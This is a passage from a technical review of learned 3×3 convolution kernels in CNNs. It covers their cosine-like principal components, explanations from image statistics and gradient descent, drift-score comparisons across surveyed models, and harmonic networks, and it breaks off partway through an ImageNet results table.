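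A symmetric population of kernels must have a symmetric mean, but a symmetric mean does not prove that the population is symmetric. For example, a layer of flat averages and left–right gradients of both signs, with no top–bottom gradients, has a symmetric mean but fails the quarter-turn test. This work includes no comparable test of the full covariance matrix.

### Neighbouring pixels and the eigenvalues

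Symmetry does not determine the eigenvalues, so explaining them also requires the statistics of images. Nearby pixels tend to have similar brightness, and this relationship is much the same everywhere in an image. *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2014) models the covariance of two pixels as a function only of the distance between them. Under that model, the covariance of the pixels in a small square patch has all eight symmetries of the square.

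In *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014), the principal components of 400,000 natural image patches of 16×16 pixels resemble the cosine waves of the discrete cosine transform (DCT). *Spectral Networks and Locally Connected Networks on Graphs* (2013) gives the usual explanation. If the covariance between two pixels depends only on their displacement, the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are sine and cosine waves. The power of natural images is roughly inversely proportional to the square of frequency, so the low-frequency waves come first.

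That argument is exact for infinite images or images that wrap around at the edges. For small patches, *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* calls the quality of the approximation non-trivial. The DCT works well in practice, and Ulicny and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it closely approximates PCA on locally correlated signals.

The approximation can be checked by hand for three pixels. If neighbouring pixels in a row have correlation ρ and the two end pixels have correlation ρ², the covariance matrix has rows (1, ρ, ρ²), (ρ, 1, ρ) and (ρ², ρ, 1). For ρ = 0.9, its eigenvectors are proportional to (1, 1.03, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1.93, 1), which are very close to the cosine vectors. They account for 91%, 6% and 2% of the variance.

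If the vertical and horizontal correlations in a 3×3 patch multiply, so that pixels one step apart in both directions have correlation ρ², then the nine components are products of these vectors, and their shares are products of the one-dimensional shares. The table gives the shares for two values of ρ, next to the survey's ratios in order of size.

| Pattern | Share for ρ = 0.9 | Share for ρ = 0.5 | Survey ratios, by rank |
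| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Two plain gradients | 0.06 each | 0.15 each | 0.18, 0.12 |
| Two second differences | 0.02 each | 0.08 each | 0.10, 0.07 |
| Opposite corners (xy) | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Two third-order patterns | 0.001 each | 0.03 each | 0.03, 0.03 |
| Finest pattern | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A correlation of 0.9 is a reasonable guess for neighbouring pixels. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (Chowers and Weiss, 2022) found correlations above 0.5 even between pixels ten apart. The survey's kernels are much less smooth. Their ratios look like those of a grid whose neighbouring weights have a correlation of about 0.5.

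The fit for ρ = 0.5 is surprisingly good for a model with a single adjustable number. However, the table matches the ratios only by rank, so a component might not have the shape listed in its row. The model also cannot produce the gap between 0.18 and 0.12, because it uses the same correlation in both directions. Nor does it explain why the correlation should be 0.5, which would require an account of how training turns image patches into kernels.

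### From patches to kernels

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, the measure of the network's errors. For a convolution kernel the nudge has a simple form:

change in kernel(j, k) = −η × Σₚ δⱼ(p) × patchₖ(p)

Here patchₖ(p) is the 3×3 piece of input channel k at position p, δⱼ(p) is the rate at which the loss rises with output j at that position, and η is the step size. The sum runs over all positions in a batch of images. Every update is therefore a weighted sum of input patches.

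If the weights δ were independent of the patches' content, and the patches were independent of one another, the updates would vary most in the directions in which patches vary most. The kernels' covariance matrix would start with nine equal eigenvalues, and the kernels would gain variance mainly along the average and the gradients. This is only a sketch, because δ changes as the network learns.

Chowers and Weiss worked out the full course of training for a simplified case. Their network has one convolution layer, no nonlinearity, and an output that averages each filter's response over the image. Let λ(i)² be the average squared coefficient of the image patches along their i-th principal component, and e(i)² the same quantity for the learned filters. With very small starting weights, after t steps:

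e(i) ∝ [1 − (1 − ηλ(i)²)ᵗ] / λ(i)

Early in training, e(i) is proportional to λ(i), so the filters have the same profile as the patches. Late in training, e(i) is proportional to 1/λ(i), and the order reverses. For example, if η = 0.1 and two components have patch energies of 1 and 0.01, then after one step the filters have 100 times as much energy along the first as along the second. After 100 steps the two are nearly equal, and in the limit the second has 100 times as much as the first. This limit is called whitening because the filter responses at different positions become uncorrelated.

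The derivation assumes that patches within an image are uncorrelated with each other and that labels are uncorrelated with individual patch components. The first assumption is false for overlapping patches. Chowers and Weiss checked the second on CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classes and found correlations near zero. They report an excellent fit between the formula and the first layers of ordinary nonlinear networks. These layers partly whiten their input, with the correlation at a distance of ten pixels falling to about 0.2 in the first layer's output.

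They also compared the energy profiles of separately trained networks. For VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG16, profiles from different random starts correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 on three datasets. Profiles from networks trained on true labels correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with those from networks trained on random labels, which carry no information about the image. Freezing the first layer at its random starting weights hardly changed the performance of the deeper networks, so accuracy does not require the first layer's regular structure. That structure seems to be a by-product of gradient descent on images.

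*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin et al., 2020) proves a related result without restricting the later layers. If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, the labels are random, and the initial first-layer weights have no preferred direction, then the principal components of the inputs are also eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the trained first-layer weights.

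The proof again uses symmetry. If the inputs are Gaussian, reversing the sign of one principal component in every input does not change their distribution, the distribution of initial weights or the training procedure. The distribution of trained weights must therefore stay the same too. This means the weights' coefficients along that component are uncorrelated with their other coefficients, so the component is an eigenvector of the weights' covariance matrix. The argument does not depend on the number of labels, the learning rate or the architecture.

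The theorem does not determine the eigenvalues. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with both real and random labels, Maennel and colleagues found that as the variance of the input increases, the variance of the weights first rises and then falls. They informally suggest that strong input directions receive larger updates, but very strong ones would drown out the rest of the signal, so training compensates. This could explain why kernels have flatter ratios than image patches, although nobody has derived the correlation of one half from it.

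The theorem also concerns full filters, which in the first layer have 27 weights, nine for each colour. It extends to single kernels if the patch covariance separates into a spatial part and a colour part, because the spatial components are then the same for every colour.

A competing explanation, from *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (Hadji and Wildes, 2020), puts less weight on the images and attributes wave-like filters to the structure of convolutional architectures. The random-label experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations, because they change the labels but keep both the images and the architecture. However, convolution alone does not guarantee uneven eigenvalues, since the GAN discriminators in the survey are also convolutional and their nine ratios are almost equal.

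### How far the explanation reaches in deep layers

Most kernels are in layers that don't take pixels as input. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, trained versions of VGG11 with 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 kernels. They averaged the spatial covariance over all pairs of channels and compared the leading eigenvectors of the eight convolution layers. The first layer had different eigenvectors from the rest. From the second layer on, the eigenvectors were nearly the same, widening slightly with depth, and the layers differed mainly in their eigenvalues. Training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or small versions of the ImageNet pictures gave the same eigenvectors, and training on random labels distorted them only slightly.

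Guth and Ménard made these comparisons by eye. For 3×3 kernels, agreement is unremarkable if the populations are close to symmetric, because at most four angles can vary. Agreement is much more informative at 7×7, where even full symmetry leaves 144 angles free, so something else must constrain the patterns.

Image statistics could explain the resemblance if the arrays inside a network have statistics similar to those of images. *SVCCA* (2017) gives some evidence of this. It examined the covariance of a channel in a ResNet trained on ImageNet and found that the covariance matrix is dense when written in terms of positions but approximately diagonal in terms of waves. The channel's principal components are therefore close to waves, as they are for images.

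Adjacent values in these arrays probably also correlate positively, because two neighbouring outputs of a 3×3 layer share six of their nine inputs on each channel. Many networks then set negative outputs to zero, so the next layer receives patches with no negative values, which overlap heavily with the flat pattern. Both properties suggest a large eigenvalue for the average.

The reasoning above is not a proof. The formula for updates is exact in every layer, but the next step requires the weights δ to be unrelated to the patches. This is more plausible for pixels, which have almost no correlation with the labels, than for deep features, which are trained to predict the labels. The inputs to a deep layer also keep changing while its kernels are being trained, and they are far from Gaussian. For such reasons, the proof by Maennel and colleagues covers only the first layer.

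They did test the idea in deeper layers. Starting from the first layer of a small network, they computed the principal components of each layer's input and used them, after scaling, as that layer's initial filters. After 1,000 training steps on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 53% with ordinary random filters, 55% with one layer initialized this way, and 56% with two or three. After 100 steps, it was 31% with random filters and 40% with three layers initialized this way. Input components are therefore a useful starting point for deep layers, which makes it plausible that training moves kernels towards them, but the experiment did not compare them with the components of the trained kernels.

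### Covariances that transfer between networks

If the covariance of kernels comes mostly from images and gradient descent, it should be similar in different networks, and one network's covariance should be useful in another. Trockman, Willmott and Kolter tested this on depthwise layers in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters* (2022). They trained a network, computed the mean and covariance of the kernels in each layer, and drew the starting kernels of a new network from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance.

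Most of their tests used ConvMixer, a simple network that alternates depthwise and 1×1 layers, on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy in per cent after 200 passes through the data for a version with eight depthwise layers of 256 kernels each. In the frozen columns, the depthwise kernels kept their starting values and only the rest of the network was trained. Each figure is the average of three runs, with standard deviations between 0.05 and 0.33.

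| Starting kernels | 3×3, trained | 3×3, frozen | 9×9, trained | 9×9, frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent random weights | 93.08 | 92.38 | 92.65 | 90.04 |
| Covariance from a network of the same size | 92.94 | 92.55 | 92.53 | 91.34 |
| Covariance from a network one eighth as wide | 92.92 | 92.27 | 92.85 | 92.00 |
| Kernels copied from a trained network | 92.97 | 92.47 | 92.62 | 92.05 |
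| Covariance from a formula | 92.84 | 92.09 | 93.21 | 93.00 |

For frozen 9×9 kernels, using a covariance from the narrow network adds two percentage points over independent weights. Copying the trained kernels adds no more than that, so the covariance contains nearly everything about them that is useful for this purpose. Covariances also transfer across depth. Trockman and colleagues started a 32-layer network by interpolating between the covariances of an eight-layer one, which worked better than using covariances from a 32-layer network.

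The formula in the last row needs no trained network. It makes each weight correlate positively with its neighbours, adds a negative correlation with the centre, and gives the central weights more variance. A single width parameter grows with depth, because the trained kernels were more diffuse in later layers. On ImageNet, the formula raised the accuracy of a 32-layer ConvMixer with 9×9 kernels from 72.2% to 75.0% after 50 passes through the data, and from 64.9% to 73.1% with frozen kernels. The gains shrank to 0.1 to 0.2 points in two larger models trained for 150 passes, and accuracy fell in one small model.

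A side experiment by Trockman and colleagues bears on the assumption that correlations multiply. They replaced each measured covariance matrix with the closest one in which the covariance of two weights is a row factor times a column factor. The components of such a matrix are products of one-dimensional vectors, as in the DCT. This simplification slightly improved accuracy.

In the 3×3 columns, by contrast, the five initializations differ by less than half a percentage point, which is close to the variation between runs, and the formula does worst. Trockman and colleagues write that kernels of this size have "very little structure to transfer". The trained 3×3 kernels in the survey do have unequal eigenvalues, so they have some structure, but it does little to help a new network. A 3×3 kernel has only nine dimensions, so 256 random kernels cover them well, and the following 1×1 layer can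 combine their outputs into whatever responses the task needs.

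## How the spread over components varies with depth, task and training

Early layers spread their variance over more components than late layers, and networks that are too large for their task concentrate it the most. The type of training image seems to matter less. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons within the survey of 647 models, and some of these comparisons include only two or three networks.

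### The drift score D

To compare two collections of kernels, Gavrikov and Keuper describe every kernel by its coefficients on the same nine components. For each component they draw one histogram per collection, with 70 equal bins that cover the full range of coefficients. If bin x holds a share P(x) of one collection and Q(x) of the other, the two histograms differ by

d(P, Q) = Σₓ (P(x) − Q(x)) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

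This is a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The drift score D averages the nine divergences, weighted by the components' explained variance ratios:

D = Σᵢ ratio(i) × d(Pᵢ, Qᵢ)

D is 0 when all nine pairs of histograms match. If every histogram were a bell curve centred on zero, D would be about 0.02 (with natural logarithms) when one collection's curves are 10% wider than the other's, and about 1.1 when they are twice as wide.

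A small D means that two collections use each pattern in similar amounts. They need not contain the same kernels, because D is computed one component at a time. Suppose two components are the left–right and top–bottom gradients. In one collection, half the kernels have coefficients (1, 1) and half have (−1, −1), so all the gradients run along one diagonal. In the other, half have (1, −1) and half have (−1, 1), so the gradients run along the other diagonal. The collections have no kernel in common, yet D is 0. D also doesn't depend on which channels a kernel connects. Shuffling all the kernels of a trained network would almost certainly ruin it, but D between the original and shuffled kernels would be 0.

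D can be large merely because of how empty bins are handled. The formula fails if a bin is empty in one collection, so Gavrikov and Keuper give every bin a small minimum share, and the result depends on that minimum. A bin with 1% of one collection and none of the other adds about 0.05 to the divergence if the minimum is one ten-thousandth, and about 0.18 if it is one ten-billionth.

Across all pairs of models in the survey, the mean divergence is largest for the first component, at 0.90. The sixth component carries only 6% of the variance but has the next largest divergence, at 0.78, ahead of the third (0.69) and the second (0.58). Models therefore differ considerably in how they use some of the minor components.

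### Random seeds and training checkpoints

Gavrikov and Keuper trained a small classifier, ResNet-9, ten times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. The runs ended with nearly the same coefficient histograms (D below 0.00053) and accuracy (94.6% to 94.9%). For MobileNet v2, D between runs reached about 0.026, roughly 50 times as much. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that the skip connections in ResNets, which let a signal bypass some layers, smooth the loss surface and lead different runs to similar solutions, although MobileNet v2 also has skip connections.

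Sampling noise is a simpler explanation. Two random samples of n kernels from the same distribution give an average D of roughly 2 × 69/n if all 70 bins are well filled. The expected noise is therefore about 0.0002 for ResNet-9, which has 729,280 kernels, and about 0.02 for MobileNet v2, which has 7,232. These estimates are rough because a network's kernels are not independent draws, but noise could account for most of the gap. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that MobileNet v2 is less reproducible.

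Gavrikov and Keuper used the same approach to test whether numerical rounding produces the "spikes" they saw in some coefficient plots. They retrained their small-image networks with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. This had little effect, and for ResNet-9 and MobileNet v2 the effect was no larger than that of changing the random seed.

In a ResNet-9 saved every ten passes through CIFAR-10, the coefficients just after initialization follow a Gaussian distribution along all nine components. During training, the spread along the main components stays about the same, while the spread along the minor ones shrinks.

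Because the analysis divides each kernel by its largest weight, only the relative widths have a clear meaning. Training may have added variance along the main components, as the argument about image patches suggests, or removed it along the minor ones. Gavrikov and Keuper used weight decay in these runs, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step and could have removed variance along the minor components. Their plots don't separate the two effects.

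### From the first layers to the last

Averaged over the survey's models, the entropy of the explained variance ratios falls from 0.75 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones, or from 5.6 to 3.2 effective components. The average share of sparse kernels changes less, from 9.9% to 14%, and is highest in the last fifth of the network.

Gavrikov and Keuper also divided each network's depth into tenths and computed D between them. The further apart two tenths are, the larger D is. The last tenth differs most from the rest, followed by the second-to-last and the first.

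A separate comparison takes kernels from the same depth in different models. Among classifiers, models differ most at the beginning and the end. Segmentation models differ mainly in their deeper layers, object detectors in the first tenth, and face detectors in the first four tenths. (At least three of the networks that the survey lists under face detection actually estimate age or gender, judging by their names.)

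Engineers who adapt a trained classifier to a new task often freeze its early layers, assuming that these are much the same in every network. Gavrikov and Keuper take the differences in the first tenth as evidence against this practice. There is reason to doubt this, because early layers tend to have few kernels. For a first layer with 192 kernels, the noise formula gives a D of about 0.7, although the formula is no longer accurate with so few kernels per bin. In their smaller survey, Gavrikov and Keuper themselves also mention undersampling as a possible cause of the extreme values they found when they compared single layers.

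The other reason is that D does not measure usefulness. The frozen random layers in the experiment by Chowers and Weiss differ from trained ones in every component, yet they were about as useful to the deeper layers.

The comparison of first layers is also incomplete. Many ImageNet networks begin with a layer of larger kernels, which the survey leaves out, so their "first tenth" starts with a later layer.

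### Architectures and tasks

In the smaller survey, the largest differences were between architectures. Models of the same family that performed the same task hardly differed, and the exceptions among the ResNets had many sparse kernels. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that any sufficiently large dataset is adequate for pretraining, the initial training of a model that engineers later adapt to another task. But most of the models in these families were trained on ImageNet, so their similarity is limited evidence that the choice of images doesn't matter.

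Classifiers, segmentation models, object detectors and GAN generators have similar kernels. Gavrikov and Keuper attribute this to the classifier that many of the other models contain. This explanation fits segmentation models and object detectors, but image generators are not usually built around a classifier.

Small groups of models can give misleading results. In the smaller survey, super-resolution (enlarging an image while adding plausible detail) looked like a strong outlier based on a single model. The larger survey has at least four super-resolution models, and Gavrikov and Keuper no longer single the task out.

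GAN discriminators are the clearest exception. Their coefficients follow nearly the same Gaussian along every component, as in an untrained network. Gavrikov and Keuper interpret this as a sign that the discriminator is "confused" because, by the end of successful training, the generated images are too good for it to distinguish from real ones.

A discriminator with near-random kernels has not necessarily failed, however, because it might rely mostly on mixing channels. Four of the survey's seven discriminators use the Progressive GAN design, and those four supply 77% of the discriminator kernels. The result may therefore reflect that design and its training recipe more than discriminators in general.

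### Fractals and medical scans

Most of the survey's image types have similar coefficient distributions. The main exceptions are fractals and medical images, and both involve only a few models.

The fractal group consists of two ResNet-50 classifiers. Their coefficients vary unusually widely along the first component, and the spread does not shrink steadily towards the last component, as it does for other groups. Gavrikov and Keuper infer that the usual components would come in a different order for these kernels and may suit them poorly. Sparse or repetitive layers are an unlikely cause, because the two networks have fewer of them than average. The unusual statistics of the synthetic training images could plausibly explain the unusual kernels, but two networks of the same architecture are a small sample.

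The medical models had clear spikes in their coefficient histograms, and many sparse kernels in the last 80% of their depth. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Does Medical Imaging learn different Convolution Filters?*, later examined each model separately and found the spikes only in CompNet, a design for outlining the brain in MRI scans. Some CompNet layers have kernels whose weights take only two values, so many kernels are alike. The likely source is an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it) at the end of CompNet, but CompNet's code was too entangled for them to confirm this.

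The survey includes three CompNets, all trained on MRI scans, but it lists two under MRI and one under CT. The same unusual architecture therefore affected the results for both image types.

The other medical models differ little from non-medical models of similar design. Gavrikov and Keuper compared two common architectures, the U-Net for segmentation and DenseNet-121 for classification, across several kinds of image:

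- U-Nets for medical scans had kernels much like those of a U-Net for pictures of cars. A U-Net for seismic data was strikingly different. The survey lists a seismic U-Net with residual blocks, so the difference may be partly architectural.
- DenseNets for chest X-rays differed slightly from one trained on ImageNet. The largest gap was between two sets of X-rays, because a network trained on a pneumonia dataset stood apart from the other X-ray models.

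A ResNet-50 for X-rays was more extreme, with only about 1% of its kernels (12,900) not sparse. Gavrikov and Keuper could not check the model's accuracy because they lacked access to the data. If it works well, a far smaller network might do the same job.

They conclude that medical images do not lead to fundamentally different kernels. The evidence supports this for the standard architectures they examined, but they judged the differences by eye from a handful of models. Large differences do occur in the pneumonia and seismic networks, whatever their cause.

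### Sparse, repetitive and random layers

Gavrikov and Keuper call a layer degenerate if its kernels are mostly near zero, mostly alike, or still random. They count a kernel as near zero, or sparse, if its largest weight is at most 1% of the largest weight in its layer. They identify random layers using the entropy threshold described earlier.

Scaling enlarges even the kernels with the smallest weights, so a kernel can be at the centre of all nine histograms only if its weights are all exactly zero. Sparse kernels therefore do not by themselves produce the "point" pattern in the coefficient plots.

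Gavrikov and Keuper trained the same architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to study the effect of excess capacity. Both datasets have 60,000 images, all the same size, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and is harder. Most of the networks are much larger than CIFAR-10 requires. ResNet-152, with 3.3 million kernels, reached 93.5% accuracy, while ResNet-9 reached 94.8% with less than a quarter as many kernels.

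Sparse kernels were most common in the networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose entropy also fell fastest with depth. Networks trained on CIFAR-100 showed both effects less strongly. Since only the dataset changed, this is good evidence that an easy task leads large networks to concentrate their kernels on fewer components. ImageNet classifiers had fewer sparse kernels than either group and a slower decline in entropy, but they also differ in architecture and training method.

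### Adversarially robust networks

An adversarial attack makes a nearly imperceptible change to an image, chosen to cause the largest possible error. Adversarial training adds these altered images to the training data, which makes the task harder without changing the network's size. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, examined 71 networks trained this way. For comparison, they trained the same 13 architectures normally on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and used existing normally trained models for ImageNet. They removed sparse kernels before the PCA.

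The components looked much the same in normal and robust networks, but their shares of the variance differed. The first component accounted for 67% of the variance in the normal networks, while the variance in the robust networks was spread more evenly. The robust networks also had fewer sparse kernels, and their entropy started to fall later in the network and fell less.

The table gives average accuracies in per cent and the drift score between robust and normal networks.

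| Dataset | Normal networks | Robust networks | Robust networks under attack | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 86.9 | 56.7 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.7 | 62.2 | 29.0 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet | 78.5 | 60.7 | 30.8 | 0.01 |

If the histograms were bell curves, a D of 0.55 would mean their widths differed by a factor of about 1.65, and a D of 0.01 would mean they differed by 7%.

Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that adversarial training uses capacity that would otherwise go unused. That fits the pattern in the table, because ImageNet leaves less spare capacity than CIFAR-10. The ImageNet networks are also smaller, averaging 2 million kernels against 9 million for the CIFAR networks. But they were trained against weaker attacks, which may also help explain the smaller difference. The comparison is further complicated because some of the robust networks were trained on additional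 images that were not used for their normal counterparts.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the groups differ most in the first layer and the last fifth of the network. In the first layer, nearly all the robust networks have many filters whose kernels have weight only at the centre, so these filters only combine the colour channels at a single pixel. Each such kernel has 4/9 of its energy in the finest cosine pattern, 4/9 in the two second differences together and 1/9 in the flat average, so it adds variance to components that are usually minor. Gavrikov and Keuper think these filters act as thresholds once the network sets negative outputs to zero, and in one network they saw small perturbations disappear from parts of the image.

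In a visual comparison of the deepest layers of one normal and one robust network, the normal network's kernels mostly resembled blurs, while the robust network's were more varied.

Varied kernels are not enough to make a network robust. Normal ImageNet classifiers have high entropy and few sparse kernels but are still easy to fool.

### Does excess capacity explain the concentration?

The survey's main result is that a few components dominate the kernels. These comparisons support the objection that this may be mainly because so many published networks are oversized or badly trained.

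The objection is less convincing about poor training than about excess capacity. An undertrained layer stays close to its random initialization, with nearly equal ratios, so it makes the collection look less concentrated. Excess capacity does lower entropy, as the CIFAR-10 networks show.

Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison without degenerate layers was inconclusive. It doesn't settle the objection, because it measured differences between groups rather than how unevenly the remaining kernels' variance was spread over the components. It also kept low-entropy layers if fewer than 14% of their kernels were sparse, so it could have included many repetitive layers.

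Stricter limits would create a different problem, because discarding layers for their low entropy raises the average entropy of the layers that remain. A fair test would have to select layers or networks by another criterion, such as whether a smaller network does equally well on the same task.

The survey's results also depend on which networks it includes. According to the kernel counts in its supplement, about 750 million of its 1.46 billion kernels come from RobustBench networks, most of them adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Twelve equally large networks supply 355 million kernels, or 24% of the total. Adversarial training spreads variance more evenly, so it probably lowers the first component's share of variance in the survey, while oversized normal networks raise it. This mix partly explains why the first component's share is 40% in the survey but 67% in the normal networks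 of the robustness study, though the robustness study also removed sparse kernels.

Excess capacity is probably only part of the explanation. Early layers average 5.6 effective components out of a possible nine, and entropy falls with depth even in ImageNet classifiers, most of which Gavrikov and Keuper do not consider oversized. So some concentration seems normal in trained networks, and excess capacity increases it. The published figures do not show how much each contributes.

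### Newer results on depthwise networks

The survey's pooled figures contain very few depthwise kernels, which some more recent work studies. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025) tested whether the spatial kernels of depthwise networks become specialized in deeper layers. They copied kernels from networks trained on other datasets, froze them and trained the rest of the new network. The new networks performed well, and did even better when the kernels came from larger and more accurate models. Babaiee and colleagues conclude that deep kernels remain general instead of becoming specific to certain classes.

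This does not necessarily conflict with the survey's finding that the last layers differ most from the others, because kernels can differ in distribution and still be useful for many tasks. Frozen kernels are also a lenient test, because training can adapt the rest of the network to them. The finding that better source networks supply better kernels is more informative, because it suggests that the content of the kernels matters.

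*The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025) makes the stronger claim that most trained depthwise kernels in this kind of network have the form ax + b, where x is one of eight shared patterns, a is a multiplier and b is a constant added to every weight. Networks with just these eight patterns as frozen kernels reached over 80% accuracy on ImageNet.

Explained variance ratios could not reveal such a structure. The constant b changes only the coefficient of the flat pattern. Without that pattern, the kernels would lie along eight lines through the origin, and the ratios could still be fairly even if those lines pointed in sufficiently different directions.

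## Networks built on the complete cosine basis

Since trained kernels vary mostly along a few cosine-like patterns, a designer could fix the patterns in advance and train only their coefficients. Ulicny and colleagues built such networks and measured lower error than with ordinary convolutions on several datasets. The improvement is puzzling at first, because a network with all nine patterns can compute exactly the same functions as an ordinary network, and under some common training rules it even learns the same kernels.

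### The same kernels in other coordinates

A kernel can be written as k = Bc, where the vector k holds its nine weights, the columns of the matrix B are the nine patterns, and the vector c holds their coefficients. Each k has exactly one c, so a layer learns the same number of values in either form.

Now let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to k, and let η be the step size. If the patterns are orthonormal, BBᵀ is the identity matrix, and one step of gradient descent on the coefficients gives:

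```
gradient for c = Bᵀg
new c          = c − ηBᵀg
new k          = B(new c) = k − ηBBᵀg = k − ηg
```

The last line is the step that ordinary training would have taken.

Momentum adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step. In the new coordinates that sum is also multiplied by Bᵀ, which B cancels. L2 weight decay penalises a kernel's energy, which is the same in both sets of coordinates, so the kernel shrinks by the same amount. Two networks that start from the same kernels and train on the same images in the same order therefore have matching kernels throughout training, apart from rounding. Random starts also match in distribution if the initial values are independent Gaussians of equal variance, because a rotation doesn't change their distribution.

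Nothing in this argument depends on cosines. It holds just as well for nine random perpendicular patterns of unit length.

### What breaks the equivalence

With optimisers that treat each coordinate separately, a kernel's updates can depend on whether the coordinates are its weights or its cosine coefficients. Adam, for example, divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of the size of that coordinate's gradients. On the first step, every coordinate with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by about the learning rate η, whatever the gradient's size. If the gradient is the same for all nine weights, Adam on the weights moves each of them by η, so the kernel moves a distance of 3η. Adam on the cosine coefficients moves only the coefficient of the average, so the kernel moves a distance of η.

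Normalising the response to each pattern also breaks the equivalence. If a layer divides a pattern's response by its standard deviation σ over the training images, then multiplies it by a learned weight w, the pattern's coefficient in the kernel is c = w/σ. The gradient for w is 1/σ times the gradient for c, and any change in w produces a change in c that is 1/σ times as large. If σ stays roughly constant, each step in c is 1/σ² times the size it would be without normalisation.

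In the model of image patches with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring pixels, the response to the average has more than 1,500 times the variance of the response to the finest pattern. Normalisation speeds up learning along the finest pattern, relative to the average, by the same factor. After training, when σ is fixed, the layer is again an ordinary convolution with a constant added to each output channel.

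Patterns of unequal length have a milder effect. If w multiplies a pattern of length L, the gradient for w is L times the gradient along the unit-length pattern, and a change in w moves the kernel L times as far. The step along the pattern therefore scales with L².

This case arises in practice. Ulicny, Krylov and Dahyot (2019), in *Harmonic Networks with Limited Training Samples*, divide each cosine pattern by the sum of its absolute values, its L1 norm. The whole-number versions of the patterns are enough to work out the resulting squared lengths, which are the energy divided by the square of the L1 norm:

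| Pattern | Energy | L1 norm | Step relative to a unit-length pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 9 | 9 | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 |
| Two second differences | 18 | 12 | 1/8 ≈ 0.13 |
| Finest pattern | 36 | 16 | 9/64 ≈ 0.14 |
| Two plain gradients | 6 | 6 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
| Two third-order patterns | 12 | 8 | 3/16 ≈ 0.19 |
| Opposite corners (xy) | 4 | 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

All the steps are smaller, but a common factor often has no effect, because multiplying all the kernels by the same number leaves the output unchanged if a normalisation step follows the layer. A network that starts from the same coefficients then trains as if the patterns had unit length, except that the kernel moves 2.25 times as fast along the xy pattern as along the average.

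Weight decay becomes uneven too. It penalises w², which equals c²/L², where c is the coefficient of the unit-length pattern and L is the pattern's length after division by its L1 norm. The penalty is therefore 9c² for the average and 4c² for the xy pattern. If all the w start with equal variance, the initial kernels also vary 2.25 times as much along xy as along the average, measured by variance. Dividing by the L1 norm thus suppresses the average, the pattern that usually dominates trained kernels. Cosine patterns without normalisation would favour the average instead, because its squared length is 9 and that of the xy pattern is 2.25.

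### The harmonic block

Ulicny, Krylov and Dahyot (2018), in *Harmonic Networks*, introduced a replacement for the convolution layer that they call a harmonic block. For 3×3 kernels it works as follows:

1. Apply each of the nine cosine patterns to each input channel separately. With 256 input channels this gives 2,304 arrays of responses.
2. Optionally, apply batch normalisation to the responses. For each channel and pattern, this subtracts the mean μ over the current batch of images and divides by the standard deviation σ.
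3. For each output channel, add up all the responses with learned weights. This is a 1×1 convolution.

With x(k) for input channel k and ψ(f) for pattern f, output channel j is:

output(j) = Σₖ Σ_f w(j, k, f) × (ψ(f) ⋆ x(k) − μ(k, f)) / σ(k, f)

The second step is there because low-frequency patterns produce much stronger responses than high-frequency ones in natural images, and the network might otherwise ignore the high frequencies.

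Storing nine response arrays per input channel takes a lot of memory. Without the second step, the block is linear, so the layer can avoid this by adding up the patterns to form ordinary kernels, Σ_f w(j, k, f) ψ(f), and then performing an ordinary convolution. This adds little work because the layer builds each kernel once and uses it at every position. For a 14×14 array, it adds 9/196, or about 5%, to the number of multiplications.

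Ulicny and colleagues timed both forms on CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels. In training, the ordinary network used 4.6 GB of memory and processed 606 images per second. The two-stage block used 14.1 GB and processed 211 images per second, while the merged form used 4.8 GB and processed 573. Median error was 3.89% for the ordinary network, 3.71% with the two-stage block and 3.78% with the merged form. The two harmonic versions are mathematically the same, so the 0.07-point difference between them gives some idea of the noise.

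The name "harmonic networks" also refers to an earlier design, from *Harmonic Networks* (Worrall, Garbin and colleagues, 2016), that makes a network's responses change predictably when the image rotates. Its filters are complex-valued circular harmonics of the form R(r)e^(i(mφ+β)), where r and φ are the distance and angle from the filter's centre. Training finds the radial profile R and the phase β, while the integer m is fixed. Rotating the input by an angle θ multiplies the response by e^(imθ). Unlike a complete cosine basis, this form restricts which filters a layer can have. *Harmformer* (2024) still uses "harmonic" in this earlier sense.

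### ImageNet and the first layer

Ulicny, Krylov and Dahyot (2019), in *Harmonic Networks for Image Classification*, tested the block on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier. They divided the patterns by their L1 norms, trained the network using gradient descent with weight decay, and normalised the responses only in the first layer. Ulicny and colleagues later reported results for the same designs after 100 passes through the data instead of 90. The table shows the percentage of images for which the network's top prediction is wrong.

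| Network | 90 passes | 100 passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 24.36 | 23.83 |
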